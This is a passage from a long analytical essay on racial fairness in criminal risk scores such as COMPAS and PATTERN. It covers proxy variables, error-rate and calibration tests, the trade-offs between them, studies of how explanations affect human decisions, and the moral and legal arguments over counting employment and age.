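The age curve suggests how ProPublica could have mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race. The 2018 preprint of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker) said that ProPublica had assumed a linear relationship with age. The published version corrects this and says that ProPublica sorted people into three broad age bins.

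Grouping ages into bins causes a similar problem. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If one bin covers everyone from 25 to 45, a regression that uses it will treat them all as the same age and attribute to race any effect of age within the bin. On the reconstructed general scale, the six years between the medians correspond to a difference of about a third of a point.

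This undermines ProPublica's estimate but does not prove that the true effect is zero. Missing answers could also have distorted the estimate, as happens in the surrogate model that uses race in place of work history. Because ProPublica and Rudin's team both modelled the score instead of rearrest, neither analysis tests whether COMPAS gives any input too much weight.

ProPublica's other evidence was that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants. Rudin and colleagues compared COMPAS with a rule that uses only age and predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. The rule's false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants. Their abstract calls the age rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, but they write in the text that COMPAS seems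 more unfair. They also cite another simple model, using age and number of earlier offences, that matched COMPAS on this measure. Age alone can produce a difference in error rates, so such a difference is not enough to show that a secret score contains a hidden measure of race.

#### Errors that an explanation cannot find

Some people in the Broward data had long records and low scores. One man with nine earlier arrests, on charges including attempted murder, had the lowest possible score for risk of violence. Rudin and colleagues suspect that someone entered his answers incorrectly, but the mistake could also be in the public records they matched to the scores.

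Errors in a model's inputs can affect parole. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score, and noticed the wrong answer on his form only afterwards. He could not prove that the error had changed his score, because the formula was secret. An attribution would have shown how much that answer contributed to the score, but he would still have had to recognise that it was wrong.

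#### The replies

Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, had already rejected ProPublica's findings. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says that ProPublica misspecified its regression models and made other errors. Northpointe also objected to the reconstruction. Its researchers Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza called the formula in the guide a "clearly informal description" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), a rejoinder, points out that the description is an equation. Northpointe's answer seems to concede that the relationship with age is not linear.

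Two of the company's technical objections are stronger. Rudin and colleagues tested whether the remainder still depended on age by comparing models with and without current age, but both versions included age at first arrest, which carries much of the same information. They also counted criminal charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated part of the analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship with criminal history began to appear. Their finding that criminal history hardly matters may therefore result partly from counting charges instead of arrests.

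Northpointe also objected to the claim that COMPAS uses 137 variables. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an earlier study, says that most of them measure a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 variables.

*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the reconstruction by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, agrees that transparency is important but denies that a simple public formula is enough, because officials make the decisions and they do not follow an equation. Chouldechova also doubts that a simple model makes bias from unrepresentative data easier to detect. The employment example supports this, since anyone could read the weight of 0.130 in a published score without knowing that 0.030 of it was proxy effect.

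Rudin and colleagues reply that many models usually predict about equally well, so designers can look for one that is also simple and fair. Such models can differ, as *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) shows using Georgia parole records that the National Institute of Justice had published for a forecasting contest. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was right 72.2 per cent of the time and a boosted model 73.7 per cent. Both predicted success for a larger share of white people than of Black people, but the gap was 6.4 percentage points for the random forest and 4.7 for the boosted model. An attribution for either model would describe only that model and could not show how much any accurate score must depend on employment or age.

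### Whether people notice a proxy

Even a correct explanation helps only if the reader can interpret it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler et al., 2024) tested whether people notice bias when a model uses a proxy instead of the protected characteristic. The experiment used responses from 350 Americans, who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time.

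The researchers took real loan records and added an invented gender to each, so that women repaid on time less often than men. Some participants saw a model that used gender directly. Others saw one that instead used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Each participant saw the model's predictions for ten applicants. The model predicted that three of the five men would repay on time, but only two of the five women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction, much like a SHAP attribution.

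The charts helped participants recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases, participants who saw the charts accepted fewer women, which made decisions less equal. Some appeared to adopt the model's bias as their own opinion, including one who rejected an applicant from a women's college because she "didn't go to a good college".

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model favoured men. They also told some of the university group which colleges were associated with women. People told both facts were more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal unless they had also seen the charts. Those who had seen the charts accepted more women than before, though their decisions were still not significantly more equal than those of people who had seen neither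 charts nor warnings. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

A parole board might find employment even harder to recognise as a proxy. Attending a women's college clearly suggests an applicant's gender, but unemployment is common in every racial group and seems relevant to risk in its own right. A bar chart showing that unemployment raised a man's score could therefore make a board member more confident in the score. However, the participants were not professional lenders, and board members who see hundreds of cases might learn to allow for a proxy.

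*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a parole experiment. The researchers asked 48 Americans without professional experience to grant or refuse parole to invented candidates based on COMPAS records. They gave every racial group the same criminal histories and reoffending rates. Participants decided eight cases alone, 16 with a recommendation labelled as coming from an AI system, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the system was against a racial group and how much each input contributed to the bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations and charts instead of producing them with a working model.

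Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent, but the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when participants worked alone to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with both recommendations and charts. Daish and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in bias.

The different numbers of cases could explain the whole fall. The researchers ignored the direction of each participant's gap, so chance errors could not cancel out. Someone with eight cases judges only four candidates of each race, so one extra mistake changes the accuracy for that race by 25 points. A participant with no racial bias and a 60 per cent chance of being right on each case would have an average gap of about 27 points over eight cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues concluded from an earlier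 simulation that the unequal numbers would not matter, but a convincing test would give every participant the same number of cases in each condition.

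## Fairness tests applied to the score's results

An auditor who doesn't know how a risk score works can still judge it by comparing its ratings with what people did afterwards. The auditor needs to know each person's rating and race, and whether they were arrested again.

### Four tests

In these formulas, P(X | Y) is the share of people in Y who are also in X. A and B are two racial groups, and "higher risk" is any rating above a chosen cut-off.

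The simplest test requires equal rates of high-risk labels, also called statistical parity:

P(higher risk | A) = P(higher risk | B)

This test ignores whether people were later arrested, so if one group has a higher arrest rate, even a score that predicted every arrest correctly would fail. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the test suitable for hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting recidivism.

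Calibration requires people with the same score to have the same rate of rearrest, whatever their group:

P(rearrested | score s, A) = P(rearrested | score s, B), for every score s

Equal predictive value makes the same demand, but only of everyone above the cut-off taken together:

P(rearrested | higher risk, A) = P(rearrested | higher risk, B)

A calibrated score can fail this test. If the cut-off for higher risk is 40 points, and most people above it score 41 in one group and 80 in the other, the higher-risk people in the second group will be rearrested at a higher rate, even though people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate in both groups.

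Equal error rates require two equalities, one for false positives and one for false negatives:

P(higher risk | not rearrested, A) = P(higher risk | not rearrested, B)

P(lower risk | rearrested, A) = P(lower risk | rearrested, B)

Predictive value and error rates use the same counts but divide them by different totals. A board member knows a prisoner's rating and wants to know how likely he is to reoffend, so the predictive value is the relevant figure. A prisoner who would not reoffend if released has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that someone like him gets a higher-risk rating.

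### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS, opens with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18, and a friend briefly took a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, stole tools from a shop. The goods were worth about $80 in each case. COMPAS scored Borden 8 out of 10 and Prater 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

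Borden is Black and Prater is white, but Borden was also 23 years younger, and COMPAS scores fall steeply with age, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The main evidence came from the records of thousands of defendants, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes it in full. The journalists counted scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as higher risk, and they followed people for two years.

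| COMPAS general score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Rated higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica based its case on the last two rows. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low rating.

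Northpointe replied that the groups should be compared on predictive value. COMPAS's predictive value was about the same for each group, and the small difference was in the opposite direction, since a higher-risk rating was correct slightly more often for Black defendants. Other researchers defended the score by showing that it was calibrated.

Black defendants were also three times as likely as white ones to be false positives when ProPublica counted only high scores, a stricter cut-off than the one some critics thought too low. Chouldechova tried every possible cut-off and found unequal error rates across the range. The same analysis found COMPAS approximately calibrated, with similar predictive values at ProPublica's cut-off and all higher ones. Both sides had therefore described the score correctly but disagreed about which property made it fair.

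### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Chouldechova showed that the two findings were connected. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its higher-risk people who are rearrested, and FNR (false negative rate) the share of its rearrested people who had a lower-risk rating. In a group of n people:

1. The number rearrested is p × n, and the number of those rated higher risk is p × n × (1 − FNR). These are the true positives.
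2. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV.
3. The number of people not rearrested is (1 − p) × n. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate (FPR).

The n cancels out, leaving:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This is an identity, so it holds for any score and any group. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

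Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 people, with base rates of rearrest of 50 and 40 per cent, and that the score has a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent in both. In the first group, 300 of the 500 people who are rearrested had a higher-risk rating, as did 200 of the 500 who are not, so the false positive rate is 40 per cent. In the second group, 240 of the 400 people who are rearrested had a higher-risk rating, as did 160 of the 600 who are not, so the false positive rate is 26.7 per cent.

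A designer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 40 per cent by wrongly rating another 80 people as higher risk, but its PPV would then fall to 50 per cent. To keep the PPV at 60 per cent, the designer would also have to correctly rate as higher risk 120 more of the people who go on to be rearrested, which would cut the group's FNR to 10 per cent, so only two of the three measures can match across the groups.

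A similar result holds for scores without a cut-off. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. The first is that scores are accurate as probabilities in each group, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.30 reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who do not reoffend. The paper proves that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and can approximately meet them only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a parole board that estimated risk without a computer would face the same conflict.

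Equal base rates make it possible to pass all the tests, but they don't guarantee it. Part of a gap in error rates may follow mathematically from unequal base rates, while the rest has another cause. The identity can be used to estimate the first part. If Black defendants in Broward County had kept their own base rate but matched white defendants' PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would have been 38.3 per cent. That is about 15 points above the white rate, so most of the 21-point gap would have remained.

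### PATTERN's results by race

The federal PATTERN score gives a different result. The National Institute of Justice published the number of men who were rearrested or returned to federal custody, by race and risk category, so the same rates can be calculated for PATTERN's general scale. Medium and high ratings count as higher risk because prisoners with those ratings lose time credits.

| PATTERN general scale, men released in fiscal year 2019 | White, one year | Black, one year | White, three years | Black, three years |
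|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 27.2% | 29.2% | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| Rated higher risk | 38.0% | 59.0% | 38.0% | 59.0% |
| Predictive value | 48.8% | 40.7% | 71.6% | 65.6% |
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 49.5% | 19.0% | 40.6% |
| False negative rate | 31.7% | 17.8% | 37.0% | 22.5% |

After one year the base rates differ by only two points, but the false positive rate is almost 23 points higher for Black men. A higher-risk rating is also correct less often for them. Predictive value and the false positive rate are therefore both worse for Black men, whereas in the COMPAS dispute each side had a test that supported it.

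Unequal base rates explain little of the gap in false positive rates between Black and white men. If the score had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for Black men as for white men, Black men's one-year false positive rate would have been 29.5 per cent, which is three points above the white rate. The actual gap was 23 points.

The one-year figures are a hard test of PATTERN, because its developers built it to predict outcomes over three years. If PATTERN predicted that a man would be rearrested and his first new arrest came in the fourteenth month, the prediction counts as a false positive after one year but as correct after three. This affects Black men somewhat more, because their base rate rose by 21 percentage points between the first and third years, compared with 16 for white men.

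The three-year figures are therefore a fairer test of the tool, but the pattern is similar. The gap in predictive value narrows from eight points to six, and the gap in false positive rates hardly changes. Base rates now explain more of the gap in false positive rates because they are further apart. If Black men had the same PPV and FNR as white men, their false positive rate would be 25.0 per cent, so the difference in base rates accounts for six of the 22 points.

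Base rates explain none of the gap in false positive rates for some groups. Hispanic men had a slightly lower three-year base rate than white men (42.3 per cent), which on its own would give them a lower false positive rate. Instead, their false positive rate was higher, at 23.4 per cent, and their predictive value was lower, at 65.5 per cent. Black women also had a lower base rate than white women (26.6 per cent compared with 34.2 per cent) but a higher false positive rate (13.1 per cent compared with 11.2 per cent).

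The institute's review correctly says that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ, but this is not enough to defend these results.

### Overprediction and underprediction

The institute itself gives most weight to what it calls differential prediction, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at different rates depending on their group. This is a failure of calibration, and it shows up in the share of men in each risk category who reoffended:

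| General risk category | White, one year | Black, one year | White, three years | Black, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 6.9% | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| Low | 17.2% | 13.8% | 32.3% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 39.9% | 30.6% | 63.1% | 55.3% |
| High | 58.0% | 50.4% | 80.4% | 75.6% |

Black men reoffended less often than white men in all four categories. Each category covers a wide range of scores, though, and the groups may have different scores within it, so the institute's consultants used a regression that compares men with the same score. The table gives each group's average difference from white men over three years. A minus sign means that the group reoffended less often than white men with the same scores, so the scale overpredicted its risk relative to theirs.

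| Men, compared with white men with the same score | General recidivism | Violent recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 points | +4.9 points |
| Hispanic | −4.3 points | +1.3 points |
| Asian | −9.3 points | −2.1 points (not significant) |
| Native American | +12.5 points | +1.4 points (not significant) |

PATTERN overpredicts general recidivism and underpredicts violent recidivism for Black men. The prison system uses the higher of a man's two risk categories, so a Black man whose general score is too high can lose credits even if his violent score is too low.

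The general scale overpredicted risk by 7.9 points for Black women and 4.4 points for Hispanic women, and underpredicted it by 11.1 points for Native American women. The overprediction for Black men and women had grown since the previous year's review, while the overprediction for Hispanic men had shrunk.

In *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) also found that PATTERN predicts recidivism accurately in all five groups but overpredicts it for some and underpredicts it for others. They call their study the first external validation of the tool, but it is not an independent check, because Labrecque and Hester also carried out the institute's review as consultants.

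All these results use rearrest, an imperfect measure of reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a white man for the same conduct, the true overprediction on the general scale is larger than 6.6 points, because the records overstate how often Black men reoffend. On the violent scale, the same bias could produce some or all of the apparent underprediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that researchers generally believe arrests for violence are less prone to this bias than arrests for minor crime.

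### The case against comparing error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a difference in false positive rates is poor evidence of discrimination. They start from how an official should decide whom to detain. Suppose that detaining someone has a cost c, preventing a crime has a benefit b, and the person will commit a crime with probability r if released. Detention is worthwhile when r × b is at least c, so the official should detain people whose risk is at least c / b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, this cut-off is 50 per cent. The cut-off is the same for everyone as long as the costs and benefits are the same for everyone.

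Applying one cut-off to everyone will usually produce unequal error rates between groups, even if the official knows each person's exact risk and treats people with the same risk identically. Suppose that everyone's risk of reoffending is either 20 or 60 per cent and the official detains anyone whose risk is above 50 per cent. In one group of 100 people, 30 have the higher risk. The official detains all 30, including 12 of the 68 people in the group who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 18 per cent. In another group of the same size, 60 people have the higher risk, and the official detains 24 of the 56 who would not have reoffended, or 43 per cent.

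Decisions about people close to the cut-off show whether an official applies the same standard to everyone. An error rate also depends on people far above and below the cut-off, so it can change even when the standard does not. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors begin charging large numbers of Black people with minor drug offences, and that courts release these defendants before trial because their risk of violence is low. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall because the group would include more low-risk people, even though the new policy had harmed Black communities.

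An auditor who looked only at false positive rates would misread both PATTERN's general scale and its violent scale. After three years, the general scale had almost the same false positive rate for Native American men (40.8 per cent) as for Black men (40.6 per cent), yet it underpredicts risk for Native American men and overpredicts it for Black men. On the violent scale, the rate was 47 per cent for Black men and 29 per cent for white men, although that scale underpredicts violence by Black men.

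Forcing the rates to be equal can also do harm. Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk of violent rearrest and assumed 25 per cent was the right cut-off for detention. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates was to use cut-offs of 17 per cent for one race and 31 per cent for the other. The paper assigns the lower figure to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, since it goes on to say that white defendants would face too strict a standard. Under these cut-offs, some white defendants would be detained while higher-risk Black defendants were released. If most violence happens within communities, Black neighbourhoods would suffer much of the harm from the extra releases.

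Another way to equalise the rates is to make the score less accurate for Black defendants. The researchers repeatedly merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and assigned everyone in the merged group the group's average risk, which left fewer people above the cut-off. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

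#### What can be said in reply

Two defences of error-rate comparisons predate this criticism and still have some force. The first, from Kleinberg and colleagues, is that when people who do not reoffend get higher average scores in one group than in another, those in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". The second is that even when one cut-off for everyone is the best policy, its mistakes can fall more heavily on members of one group who do not reoffend.

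Chouldechova measures that burden. If a higher-risk rating brings a longer penalty, the average difference in penalty between two groups of people who do not reoffend is:

(longer penalty − shorter penalty) × (FPR in one group − FPR in the other)

In federal prison, a higher-risk rating can reduce the credit a man earns over a full year of programmes by about 60 days. With PATTERN's three-year figures, the formula gives a gap of 60 × 0.216, so among men who would not be rearrested, Black men would earn on average about 13 fewer days of credit a year than white men. This is an illustration, because the men in the data left prison before the credits existed and not everyone qualifies for them. It also assumes that a higher rating brings a penalty. If it brings extra help instead, as the designers of Louisiana's TIGER intended, a man wrongly rated high-risk would benefit.

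Corbett-Davies and Goel also concede that a single cut-off is best only if errors do the same harm whoever the defendant is. They accept that detaining Black defendants might do more social damage, which could justify different cut-offs. They also accept that a score trained on arrests can overstate the risk that minorities pose. In that case, two people with the same score do not have the same risk, and applying one cut-off would not treat them equally.

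On PATTERN's general scale, a total of 40 points makes any man medium risk, but a Black man with 40 points is less likely to reoffend than a white man with 40. The scale therefore holds Black men to a stricter standard of risk, so it fails both the test that Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer and the one they reject. Their argument shows that the false positive rates exaggerate the problem, but it does not justify dismissing the racial gap in PATTERN's results. The 6.6-point overprediction is better evidence of unfairness than the 22-point gap in false positives.

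### Why the tests cannot single out employment or age

All four tests evaluate a score as a whole, so they do not show which input caused a failure or whether every input in a passing score belongs there. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the second problem with a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, so it rates applicants only by zip code and ignores their incomes and credit histories. If Black and white borrowers in the same area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still turns away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas. A parole score based only on neighbourhood could pass the calibration test in the same way.

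The invented example of 2,000 people leaving prison shows how little the tests reveal about a proxy. Suppose the score rates everyone who was unemployed before prison as higher risk. The weight on unemployment is the same in the original and race-neutral versions, but 0.030 of it is a proxy effect in the original and none of it is a proxy effect in the race-neutral version.

| | Original: group B | Original: others | Race-neutral: group B | Race-neutral: others |
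|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Predictive value | 50.0% | 40.0% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| False positive rate | 55.6% | 26.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| False negative rate | 34.8% | 63.6% | 32.5% | 62.7% |

The rates of higher-risk labels are identical in the two versions and the error rates are nearly identical, so neither reveals the proxy effect. Predictive value does differ. In the original version, unemployed people in group B are rearrested more often than unemployed people outside it, but the score leaves out this extra risk. The score therefore underpredicts risk for group B, even though the proxy effect has raised the group's average score.

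PATTERN's general scale makes the opposite error for Black men, overpredicting their rearrest. Leaving out race cannot cause overprediction for a group whose members have a higher risk of rearrest than other people with the same inputs, so the error must have another source. One possibility is that an input such as criminal history predicts rearrest less accurately for Black men than for white men, perhaps because police recorded more of Black men's minor offences. Another is that arrest patterns have changed since the developers collected their data. The institute thinks that such changes may contribute, but they cannot explain all the overprediction for Black women, which was already present in the original data. The published results do not show how much any one input contributes.

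The tests also cannot distinguish employment from age. If the 900 unemployed people in the example were instead people under 30 with the same rearrest rates, every figure in the table would stay the same, even though race affects employment but not age.

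## Fairness rules about which facts may count

Tests of a parole score's results do not distinguish employment from age, so anyone who wants to include one and exclude the other has to argue about the two facts themselves. Some of these arguments are moral, some are constitutional, and others require the score to meet a mathematical condition.

### The moral objection to employment

The objection to counting employment has two premises and a conclusion:

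1. The state should not keep anyone in prison longer for being poor.
2. A poor work record largely reflects poverty.
3. So an item that adds points for a poor work record keeps people in prison longer for being poor.

*Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2014) makes this case against the scores judges use at sentencing and adds that virtually the same case applies to parole.

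Few people would reject the first premise, but it is ambiguous. A board that refused a man parole out of contempt for the poor would plainly be holding him for being poor, whereas a board that counts unemployment because it predicts rearrest can say it is holding him for his risk. The conclusion follows only if the premise also rules out holding people longer for a risk the state infers from their poverty.

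That is a stronger claim, and some people reject it because employment predicts harm. If the item helps a board identify people who will commit crimes, leaving it out means that some people will be victims of crimes the board could have prevented. The American Law Institute's draft revision of its Model Penal Code, which Starr criticises, takes this view of risk prediction in general. According to the draft, a justice system that ignores reasonably accurate predictions "knowingly permits victimizations in the community that could have been avoided".

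Predicting rearrest is not enough to justify an input. In the invented example of 2,000 people leaving prison, membership of group B adds as much to the risk of rearrest as unemployment does, but hardly anyone would let a parole board count race for that reason. Anyone who defends the employment item has to explain how unemployment differs from race. The usual explanation is that people have some control over whether they work, which relies on the second premise.

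The second premise is true on average, as the evidence on schooling and hiring suggests, but not of everyone. Some people turn down work they could have had, and some people from comfortable families have short work histories. An employment item gives them the same points as people who could not find a job. Starr notes that a judge, by contrast, can ask whether a particular person is trying to find a job. Even if it is fair to penalize someone for choosing not to work, that does not justify the same penalty for someone nobody would hire.

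Excluding employment history because it reflects poverty may also require excluding criminal records, which reflect poverty to some extent because poor neighbourhoods have more police and fewer legal ways to earn money. The psychologist John Monahan has proposed a sentencing rule that would keep criminal records by counting only the risk factors that also bear on blame, which means past and present crimes. His rule would exclude employment, however well it predicts reoffending, because being out of work is not a wrong. It would also exclude current age. But a parole board that considers only risk can reply that the judge has already dealt with blame.

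#### Whether a score makes things worse

Some defenders of risk models accept that something is wrong with counting work history but say that parole boards do it anyway. Starr calls this the "So what else is new?" defence. A board member who reads that a man has never held a job may count this against him more heavily than any score would, and a score at least gives the fact a fixed weight.

Starr replies that a score also changes how much weight risk gets relative to other factors, and reports a small experiment that tested this. All participants read the same facts about two defendants who had committed slightly different versions of the same crime, but half also saw each defendant's risk score. Participants who saw no scores gave the longer sentence to the defendant who seemed more to blame, while those who saw the scores gave it to the defendant with the higher score. Starr calls the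 results tentative, since judges in real cases might act differently. The effect might also be smaller on a parole board, which already focuses mainly on risk.

Another defence is that a score makes the weighing visible. Anyone could see that the federal Salient Factor Score gave a point for six months of work, and could object to it. Nobody can see how much weight a board member privately gives to the same fact. This defence does not apply to Louisiana's TIGER, because its scale is not published. Starr considers openness part of the harm, because a state that awards points for poverty tells poor people that it considers them dangerous. That seems a better reason to remove the employment item than to hide it, since a hidden item would keep the same people in prison.

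Some advocates would use risk scores only to shorten prison time. Starr doubts that judges could ignore a high score after seeing it, and asks why leniency should go to the better-off. The federal employment item shows the difficulty, because it gave a point for work and deducted none for unemployment, yet a person without the point could still serve a longer term.

### Whether the same objection applies to age

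One could similarly argue that the state should not hold anyone longer for being young. A common answer is that youth is not a lasting disadvantage because, as Starr puts it, "everyone has it and then loses it." A rule that is harsh to people at 24 and lenient to them at 45 treats everyone the same over a whole life. This reasoning does not extend to poverty, because not everyone goes through it.

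This answer works well for a rule such as a minimum driving age, which applies to everyone throughout life. A risk score applies only to people in prison, and it uses their age when staff assess them. On PATTERN, a man who first goes to prison at 45 never gets the 35 points for being under 26. A man who is in prison only from age 20 to 25 gets those points but never gets the lower score for being older.

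Starr's own reply is that most young people in prison are poor men of colour. A 2008 report from the Pew Center on the States found that one in nine Black men aged 20 to 34 was behind bars. Keeping young people in prison longer takes a large part of one generation away from communities that have already lost many people to prison. The burden of an age item is therefore not spread evenly over everyone who was ever young, though this does not show that the item makes anyone's risk estimate wrong.

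People imprisoned young have the best reason to reject the turn-taking argument. Someone who starts a life sentence at 17 is in prison during the years when other people outgrow crime and build a work record. If the score also counts his age at first arrest, that item will never change as he gets older.

Whether a person can control a factor does not separate age from employment either. Prison Legal News' *Computer Risk Assessments Gaining Popularity in Granting Paroles* quotes a 2014 speech in which Eric Holder, then attorney general, said that sentences should not depend on "unchangeable factors that a person cannot control". Taken literally, that standard would exclude current age more clearly than employment, since many people can influence whether they work.

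A better test is whether an injustice helped to produce the fact. Discrimination and bad schools are part of why some people were out of work, and uneven policing is part of why some were first arrested young. By this test, a parole board may count current age, which no injustice produced, but should be suspicious of employment history and age at first arrest.

### What American law forbids

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone "the equal protection of the laws". Courts mostly interpret this as an anti-classification rule, under which the government needs a special justification to treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, even when doing so would help a disadvantaged group. Under a rival interpretation, anti-subordination, the law should stop practices that keep a disadvantaged group down, whether or not those practices mention the group.

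An employment item is vulnerable under the second interpretation, but under the first it is mostly safe from a challenge based on race. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law does not violate equal protection simply because it affects a larger share of one race than of another. A prisoner would therefore have to show that officials chose the item to disadvantage a racial group.

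Some people would extend anti-classification to proxies. Yang and Dobbie cite a 2019 federal housing proposal that would have let landlords screen tenants by algorithm as long as no input was a "substitute or close proxy" for a protected characteristic. Since almost every input is correlated with race, such a rule depends on how strong the correlation must be for an input to count as a close proxy.

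How strong a justification the government needs depends on the characteristic:

| Characteristic | What the government must show | Use in risk tools |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Strict scrutiny: a compelling interest, and a policy narrowly tailored to it | None of the common tools |
| Sex | Intermediate scrutiny: an important objective, and a policy substantially related to it | PATTERN's separate scales for men and women |
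| Age | Rational basis: a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim | Current age in most tools |
| Wealth | Usually rational basis | Employment, if courts treat it as a sign of poverty |

The rule against using race is nearly absolute. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a death penalty case, the Supreme Court said it would be "patently unconstitutional" to argue that a defendant is dangerous because of his race. The criminologist J.C. Oleson has argued that a risk score including race could survive strict scrutiny, comparing it to university admissions that treated race as a "plus factor". The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2023, which leaves the analogy with little support.

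Scholars disagree about whether risk models may use sex. Monahan expects separate scales for men and women to survive legal challenge, because men commit more violence and preventing violence is an important objective. Starr replies that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to accept group averages as a defence for treating men and women differently, even when the averages are accurate. In 1978, for example, it ruled under employment law that Los Angeles could not charge female employees more for their pensions, although women live longer on average.

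#### Starr's case against counting poverty

The Supreme Court has often said that poverty alone does not trigger close scrutiny, which seems to protect an employment item in a risk model from legal challenge. Starr argues that criminal justice is an exception. In *Griffin v. Illinois* (1956), the Court struck down a rule that made defendants pay for the trial transcript they needed to appeal. A state did not have to offer appeals, but if it did, it could not price poor people out of them. The same reasoning would answer the objection that nobody has a right to parole.

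The most relevant precedent is *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983). Bearden, who was on probation, had lost his job and could not pay the rest of his fine and restitution, so a judge sent him to prison. Georgia argued that his poverty made him more likely to commit crimes, and cited studies that dealt mainly with unemployment and reoffending. The Court unanimously ruled against the state, saying that grouping Bearden with other poor people and classing him as dangerous on that basis "would be little more than punishing a person for his poverty". Starr concludes that a risk score that adds points for unemployment does what Georgia tried to do, and that employment, education and income are interchangeable signs of poverty.

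Yang and Dobbie collect several replies. The law professor Aziz Huq rejects Starr's broader claim that the tools amount to overt discrimination, calling it a "dubious proposition" and an inaccurate statement of current law. Dawinder Sidhu, another legal scholar, thinks courts should strike down the use of race, religion and sex but presume that socioeconomic inputs are constitutional. Christopher Slobogin would exclude race and allow other facts besides crimes only if they appreciably improve prediction. He expects age and sex to pass this test. Under this test, whether a tool could use employment would depend on the evidence for that tool.

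Both sides can draw support from *Bearden*. The Court also said that a judge choosing a sentence may consider a defendant's "employment history and financial resources". Starr reads this as permission to ensure that people who cannot pay a fine are still punished, but not to punish them more. That reading fits the Court's rejection of Georgia's prediction argument. But a judge could treat parole differently, because Bearden went to prison for being unable to pay, whereas a prisoner seeking parole is already serving a sentence for a crime. When Yang and Dobbie wrote in 2020, no court had settled how anti-classification applies to predictive algorithms.

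### Canada and the European Union

Canada's leading case was about whether a score was accurate for the people who received it. Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), had spent more than 30 years in federal custody on two life sentences. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, including Static-99, a forerunner of the Static-99R that many American parole boards use. According to the Supreme Court of Canada (2018), he argued that the tools had been developed and tested mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

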